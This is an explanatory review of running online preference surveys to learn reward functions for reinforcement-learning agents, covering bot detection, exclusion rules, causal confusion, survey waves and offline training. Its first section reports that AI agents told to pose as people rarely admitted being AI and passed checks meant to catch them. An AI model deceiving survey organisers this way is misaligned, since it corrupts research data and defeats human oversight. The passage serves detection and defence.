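### Do videos keep software out?

A program can pick a number from 0 to 10 without watching the clip. Pairs with an obvious answer will catch a program that ignores the videos, but not a model that can see them. *PlaylistEval* tests models that judge which of two written answers about a long video is better. In an experiment reported in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026), agents that could process images solved a visual puzzle meant to catch them. Nobody seems to have tested agents on a survey of behaviour clips, but organisers should not rely on video to keep them out.

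Rilla and colleagues ran nine agents through one survey and found that no single check caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people best, while clicks and timing were much less reliable. Agents are therefore harder to detect in a preference survey, which may contain no written answers. Half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's data involved non-written answers, which the platform's detector for AI-written text does not cover. Asking participants to explain one or two of their choices in a sentence would provide some text to examine.

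It also makes sense to ask people directly whether they used AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found the question surprisingly effective for its low cost. It does little against an agent told to pose as a person. The agents in Rilla and colleagues' test had such instructions and rarely admitted to being AI. Repeating a comparison with the two videos swapped might reveal some automated judges, because the models in *PlaylistEval* favoured one position and the human raters did not.

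Platforms have added their own defences. In February 2026 Prolific launched a check for automated browsers that works with any type of question. In the company's own test, it caught all 125 surveys completed by five agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Even for those five agents, the true miss rate could still be about 2%. CloudResearch requires a government identity document that matches a selfie, and monitors typing and mouse movements. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that nobody has independently tested such measures against people who are trying to defeat them.

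The choice of survey tool can also leave a study unprotected against automated answers. Prolific refunds twice the cost of any submission its check flags, but Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* limits this refund to studies made with a few listed survey tools. Bewley and Lecue used Google Forms, which is not listed. However, they recruited through research groups and personal contacts, so their participants had little reason to automate their answers.

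### Exclude or down-weight?

Whether exclusion improves the data depends on how many participants are careless. The table shows how many careful labels the data are worth, starting from 620 labels. It assumes five obvious pairs per participant and the same 97% accuracy for careful participants.

| Share of random clickers | Keep everyone | Exclude after two mistakes | Exclude after one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
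| 2% | 595 | 600 | 521 |
| 10% | 502 | 542 | 477 |
| 30% | 304 | 398 | 367 |

If 10% of participants click at random, excluding people for a single mistake is worse than excluding no one, because most of the people it removes are careful participants. Justin Sulik, a psychologist interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform, so 10% is realistic. The harm is smaller if the organisers can afford to replace the people they exclude.

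*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of screening 11,114 opinion-poll respondents. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method was reliable. Matching respondents to a voter register increased the error because it also removed genuine ones.

As a compromise, researchers can give doubtful answers less weight. Watson's *KI verfälscht Online-Forschung mit Fake-Umfragen* reports a proposal by researchers in Lucca and Cambridge to estimate the probability that each submission came from a person and weight the data accordingly. Obvious pairs allow a similar calculation for carelessness. If 10% of participants click at random, someone who gets four of five obvious pairs right has a 12% probability of being a random clicker, so their answers could get a weight of 0.88. Someone who gets three right has an 81% probability,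 so their answers could get a weight of 0.19. A single mistake barely raises the estimate above the initial 10%, which is why a rule that allows one mistake works so well.

Down-weighting a participant's answers wastes less data than excluding them when the evidence about that person is unclear, but the weights depend on guesses, such as the 10% and 97% used here. Exclusion is easier to explain and better for clear cases, such as someone who answered 40 pairs in 30 seconds. With either method, the evidence should come from checks rather than from how often a participant disagrees with the others, because disagreement may reflect a real difference in taste.

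### Why the rules should come first

Organisers who choose their exclusion rules after seeing the results can unintentionally bias those results. For example, three possible limits on mistakes, three minimum response times and two rules for repeated pairs give 18 possible datasets. If the organisers train an agent on each and report the best, part of its success will be luck. They may also be more likely to see carelessness in participants whose preferences surprise them.

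Knox and colleagues set their threshold of 4.5 after looking at a histogram of comprehension scores, to balance high standards against keeping enough data. This is less of a problem than setting it after looking at the preferences, but they could have set it in advance using a histogram from a pilot study. Gordon and colleagues registered their study before collecting the data.

The written plan should specify the checks, the number of mistakes allowed, and whether failing removes one answer or all of that person's answers. Afterwards, the organisers should report how many people each rule removed and refit the reward model on everyone's answers. They should also report any differences in how the two reward models rank the clips.

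### Consent and ethics review

Checks also affect what participants agree to, so the consent form should mention that some pairs test attention and list what the page records. *PAWS* did not need ethics approval, partly because its institution doesn't require it for anonymous, low-risk labelling. Recording mouse movements to detect fraud makes it harder to argue that a study is anonymous and low-risk. Kharyal and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent for a similar study of robot clips.

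Participants in the study by Knox and colleagues never saw the approved consent form because of a technical error. The researchers reported the error to their review board, which let them use the data. They had stored workers' platform identifiers only to link the preferences to the comprehension scores, and deleted the identifiers afterwards.

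## Does a reward learned from a survey train a good agent?

After the survey closed, Bewley and Lecue fitted one reward function per task and trained five new agents on each. The agents started from scratch in the simulator, trained for as many episodes as the pilot agent had, and received only the learned reward. They then scored the agents' behaviour with the ground-truth reward, as Bewley and Lecue had done for agents trained on synthetic labels.

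| Task | Synthetic labels | Survey labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | As good as the pilot agent | Slightly worse than with synthetic labels |
| LunarLander | Slightly worse than the pilot agent | Slightly worse than with synthetic labels |
| FoodLava | Slightly worse than the pilot agent | Crossed most of the maze but did not go on to the food |
| RoboCar | As good as the pilot agent | Sometimes reached the goal, sometimes never moved towards it |

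In Pendulum, the reward learned from the survey was high when the rod was upright and turning slowly. In LunarLander, it was high when the lander was in a column above the landing pad. Participants had found these two tasks easier to judge than the two in which the agents failed. With only four tasks, a random ranking would rank the two successful tasks as easiest one time in six, so this is weak evidence that difficulty ratings predict success, but asking participants for the ratings takes almost no effort.

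All five agents for each task used the same reward function, so differences between them show how much results varied by chance in training, but not how they would have changed with a different group of 62 participants.

### Causal confusion

Bewley and Lecue attribute both failures to *causal confusion*, in which a reward model rewards behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. The food in FoodLava occupies 4% of the maze, but the reward learned from the survey was high throughout the upper third. In most of the pilot agent's videos, a dot that reached the upper third went on to the food. Participants may have preferred these videos only because of the food, but each label applied to a whole video.

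The method of fitting the rewards turned this coincidence into a reward. If trajectory $i$ has score $\mu_i$ and spends $N_{xi}$ of its $T$ steps in region $x$, the reward for each step in that region is

$$r_x=\frac{\sum_i N_{xi}\,\mu_i}{T\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

Suppose five videos show the dot crossing the upper third in 20 steps and then staying in the food, and each has a score of 1. If we leave out the constant $T$, the food and the rest of the upper third both get a reward of 1, so the agent gains nothing by taking the last few steps into the food. If a thousand more people judged the same videos, the scores $\mu_i$ would become more accurate, but the two regions would still get the same reward. Adding one video with a score of −1, in which the dot stayed in the upper third but outside the food for 150 steps, would lower the reward for the rest of the upper third to −0.2 and leave the food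 at 1.

In RoboCar, the learned reward was only partly sensible. It was highest within 1.16 units of the goal and somewhat lower, but still positive, within 5.84 units. Further away, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of its starting position. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for facing more than about 124 degrees away from the goal.

The corridor arose because the car started every episode facing right. This made goals on the right the easiest to reach, and most successful videos showed the car driving straight ahead. The reward for facing away from the goal came from the obstacles. Successful cars often turned away to get round an obstacle and then drove quickly towards the goal, while many unsuccessful ones drove directly at the goal and spent a long time stuck against an obstacle.

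As an example with invented numbers, suppose a successful car scores 1 and, while far from the goal, spends 40 steps facing away from it and 10 facing it. An unsuccessful car scores −1 and spends 5 steps facing away and 150 facing the goal. With equal numbers of both kinds of car, the formula gives 0.78 for facing away and −0.88 for facing the goal.

Bewley and Lecue examined the training of one RoboCar agent in detail. By episode 50, it had learned to avoid the penalised regions, which limited its exploration. Its visits to the region around the goal peaked at about episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. In one late episode, it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

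The source of the videos made these mistakes likely. A pilot agent that receives the ground-truth reward gains little by stopping just short of the food, so its later videos contain few of the near misses that would show participants' priorities. An agent trained on the learned reward then finds those near misses. More random pairs from the same videos would improve the scores and cover more of the pilot's trajectories, but they would not add the missing behaviour. Organisers could add it by starting the car in random directions, showing successes with goals on every side, and recording agents that almost complete the task.

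The videos can't be the whole explanation, however, because synthetic labels for the same 1,000 RoboCar trajectories produced agents as good as the pilot. Those labels were perfectly consistent, and the program used earlier answers to choose later pairs. The survey had neither advantage, and Bewley and Lecue did not test the two separately. Better pairs or more consistent answers might therefore have produced good RoboCar agents even without new videos.

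A neural network trained directly on the comparisons might also have helped, because it doesn't have to spread a trajectory's score evenly over its steps. But if two events occur together in every video, no fitting method can identify from the labels which one people liked.

### What happens when the reward stops changing

Participants in a single-round survey never see how agents trained on the learned reward behave. This matters because the reward can stay fixed after labelling ends, as it did in Bewley and Lecue's live experiment once the only participant had given all 600 labels.

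In the first FoodLava run, labelling stopped after 100 of the 400 training episodes. The region with the highest learned reward surrounded the food but was slightly too large, and the agent sometimes stopped just outside the food. In LunarLander, labelling stopped after 100 of 200 episodes. The learned reward was high near the ground whatever the craft's speed, so the agent descended fast and crashed. In both tasks, the agent's ground-truth reward fell after labelling ended, although its learned reward was still high.

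For the second runs, the participant spread the same number of labels over 300 episodes in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander. The FoodLava reward no longer extended beyond the food. The LunarLander reward now favoured a slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55 units. Both agents almost matched the pilot.

Each task had only one run of each kind, and the participant had already seen what went wrong the first time. In the second LunarLander run, only ten episodes remained after labelling ended, which left little time for performance to decline. The FoodLava result is more convincing because the agent trained for another 100 episodes without getting worse.

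Christiano and colleagues saw endless rallies in Pong for a similar reason when they gathered all their labels at the start of training. An agent early in training often misses the ball but rarely scores, so its clips can teach a reward model that losing a point is bad but provide few examples of winning one. The agent can then earn a high predicted reward by returning the ball forever. They concluded that human feedback should generally continue throughout training.

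### Collecting answers in waves

Organisers can run a survey in several waves, as a compromise between a single survey and live collection. They fit a reward after the first wave, train an agent on it, record its behaviour and put the new videos in the next wave. Participants can still answer whenever they like. If each wave stayed open for a week, as Bewley and Lecue's survey did, four waves would take about a month plus training time.

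Later waves should usually be larger. If every wave has the same number of labels, early trajectories end up with more comparisons because they are available for longer. Bewley and Lecue corrected for this in their live experiments with a formula for the number of labels in batch $b$:

$$k_b=k\,\frac{f^2(2b-1)-f}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $k$ is the total number of labels, $n$ is the final number of trajectories and $f$ is the number of trajectories added before each batch. Every pair must include at least one new trajectory. For 620 labels and four waves of 50 trajectories, the formula gives 38, 116, 194 and 272 labels. If each person rates ten pairs, the organisers need about 4, 12, 19 and 27 people. Thirty-eight labels can connect at most 39 of the first 50 trajectories, so organisers may prefer to collect more labels in the first wave and accept some unevenness.

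Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. They collected labels in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart, a method very close to survey waves. For each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs, and the majority answer became the label. Each round added 100 usable pairs to the reward model's data. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave an average of 138 answers each.

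The table shows each agent's return as a share of the return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. The last round of labels came at step 190,000.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

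The two kinds of label worked equally well while collection continued, but agents trained on human labels did worse than the others once it stopped. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people can't guide an agent as precisely when its behaviour is already close to the target. Participants agreed with each other more in the last rounds than at the beginning, so confusion is probably not the main reason. They may have agreed on a standard that differed from the benchmark's. In the published example, the robot trained to walk was running instead, with both feet off the ground.

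Metcalf and colleagues did not compare their ten rounds with a single survey of the same size. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), starting with a fixed set of preferences and then adding live ones brought the final policy closer to the best possible one. This gives some support for running a first survey and then adding later waves, but it doesn't show how many waves are worthwhile.

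Training can continue between waves. In a system built by Yuan and colleagues, remote annotators label clips through a web page while the agent trains. The program adds 20 random pairs of clips to the queue every 10,000 training steps and refits the reward model after every 50 new labels. With 200 labels, a simulated walking robot learned to do repeated front flips. Organisers who use this system with volunteers need to limit how far the agent trains on an old reward, since volunteers may label clips much more slowly than the agent produces them.

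### Results from fixed datasets

Large sets of labels collected before training have produced good agents. Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on their crowd's labels and used the models to assign rewards to existing recordings of behaviour. They then trained agents with *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns only from recordings, without trying out actions itself.

The table compares the crowd's labels with synthetic labels and the ground-truth reward. In the first three rows, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The driving row shows how often the car reached its destination, and the remaining rows show game scores.

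| Test | Ground-truth reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, 6 datasets | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand, 9 datasets | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving, 3 situations | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
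| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Crowd labels beat synthetic ones in all five Atari games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. In driving, the advantage came from turning left across traffic (70% against 52%) and, to a lesser extent, from cruising (62% against 55%). The two were about equal when other cars cut in. The ground-truth reward for driving combined eight hand-written terms, so matching it with simple comparisons is useful.

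The choice of training algorithm could matter more than the source of the labels. The first four rows used implicit Q-learning, the most reliable of three algorithms. Under conservative Q-learning, the locomotion average fell to 50.1 for crowd labels and 50.9 for synthetic ones, although agents trained on the ground-truth reward still scored 78.3. Under the third algorithm, agents trained on crowd labels scored 51.9 with a simple reward network and 71.8 with a transformer, which can take earlier events in the clip into account.

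### Why offline training is more forgiving

The agents in Bewley and Lecue's survey experiment learned from a fixed set of labels but then practised freely in the simulator, so they could reach and stay in states where the reward was wrong. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to the actions in the recordings, for example by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. An error in the reward does less damage if the agent rarely reaches the states it affects.

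This also means an agent can do well with a useless reward. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards. The averages below come from four locomotion datasets, scored from 0 to 100 as above, and four robot-arm tasks.

| Reward | Locomotion score | Robot-arm success |
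|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 93.6 | 71% |
| Random numbers | 58.3 | 49% |
| Zero at every step | 50.4 | 51% |
| Ground truth with the sign reversed | 9.6 | 34% |

The robot arm still succeeded about half the time with zero reward at every step, because the agent largely copied the recordings. It succeeded a third of the time even when the reward penalised good behaviour.

Results from offline training therefore need a comparison with an agent that received no useful reward. For their driving task, Yuan and colleagues recorded 800 drives by an agent that succeeded 40% to 80% of the time and 200 by one that succeeded at least 95% of the time, so between about half and four fifths of the drives were successful. An agent that copied these drives at random might succeed nearly as often as the one trained with crowd labels, which succeeded 71% of the time. Yuan and colleagues did not include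 such an agent in their driving comparison.

The quality of the reward model can also make little difference to the final agent. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but offline training with them on 12 tasks always produced agents of similar quality.

Offline training is sensible if the survey's recordings include reasonably good behaviour. It reduces the risk that the agent will exploit a gap in the labels, but makes it harder to discover behaviour much better than anything recorded. For a new task with only clumsy recordings, the agent has to practise, and the organisers need later survey waves to catch its mistakes.

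### Do human labels work as well as synthetic ones?

Agents trained on human labels usually do somewhat worse on the ground-truth reward than agents trained on synthetic labels. In live experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient in most robotics tasks. In most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Human labels did better than synthetic ones in Enduro because annotators rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent learn before it could pass one.

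In the most recent comparison, Luu and colleagues used only ten labelled pairs per task. A video model compared these clips with thousands of unlabelled ones, and a program used the similarities to infer the missing labels. The average result across seven tasks was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with synthetic labels.

Most of the gap came from two walking datasets. In one, the agent scored 90.8 with human labels, 108.1 with synthetic labels and 100.7 with zero reward, so the human labels may have made it worse. In the four robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded 67% of the time with human labels, 68% with synthetic labels, 51% with zero reward and 71% with the ground-truth reward. Human labels therefore provided about four fifths of the improvement that the ground-truth reward gave over zero reward. Synthetic labels did not work on one hopping dataset even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues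 used human labels there and reached 91.1, slightly above the 87.5 reached with the ground-truth reward.

Agreement with synthetic labels is a poor guide to whether human labels will train a good agent. After the first round in the study by Metcalf and colleagues, majority answers matched synthetic labels on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Yet agents trained briefly on the human labels did better in all three tasks than those trained on the synthetic labels. At that stage the robot mostly moved at random, and people often called a tie, whereas the synthetic labels included no ties. Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not reliably help. Compared with a random selection of pairs, it lowered the walking result from 0.87 to 0.56 and raised the running result only from 1.01 to 1.08.

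*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% of human labels in one robot-hand dataset and 55% in another contradicted the ground-truth reward. It treats these labels as noise and finds that all the tested methods got worse as the error rate in synthetic labels approached 50%. But people who clicked at random would contradict the reward only about half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that at least some people were judging something else, such as how natural the movement looked. The benchmark can't show whether they were wrong to do so.

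### Judging success without a ground-truth reward

A real application has no hidden formula to provide a final score. The learned reward can't replace it, because agents scored well on it even when they failed. In RoboCar, Bewley and Lecue compared two late episodes that were both in the top 10% by learned reward. The car approached the goal in one and drove away from it in the other.

Predicting held-out answers correctly is not enough either. The held-out pairs come from the same survey, so if no video shows a dot waiting beside the food, a reward model can pass this test and still reward that behaviour wrongly, causing the agent to fail. A better test uses situations where the real goal and the features that usually accompany it occur separately. For RoboCar, the organisers could place the goal behind the car, and for FoodLava they could check whether the reward is higher inside the food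 than just outside it. Bewley and Lecue could read such errors directly from their decision trees, but with a neural network, organisers have to calculate the reward for chosen examples.

People also need to watch the trained agent. Christiano and colleagues described the goal in ordinary language and judged videos against it. With 900 labels and less than an hour of human time, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright. With 800 labels, a simulated cheetah learned to run on one leg. Christiano and colleagues gave these labels themselves, so these results show what the method can do with informed annotators.

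Independent judges who don't know which agent they are watching provide stronger evidence. Yuan and colleagues trained a walking robot whose movement could be set to look more or less human. They showed videos of three settings to five people who did not know which was which. All five identified the most human-like setting, and four identified the least human-like. Five people guessing would all pick the most human-like setting 0.4% of the time. However, the five judged only one set of three videos.

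The natural final step for an online survey is a second, smaller survey with new participants. They could compare episodes of the trained agent with episodes of an agent trained on zero reward, or of the system the trained agent is meant to replace, without knowing which is which. If 50 people each judge two pairs and prefer the trained agent in 65 of the 100 cases, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The organisers should draw the episodes at random, including failures, and vary the starting conditions.

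Some goals also have outcomes that can be counted. Luu and colleagues recorded whether a real robot arm lifted a banana. It succeeded in eight of ten attempts with their method and five of ten with a reward learned from the human labels alone. This difference could easily be due to chance, so organisers should plan for many more than ten attempts. Counting successes also misses qualities such as smoothness and caution, which may be the reason for running a preference survey.
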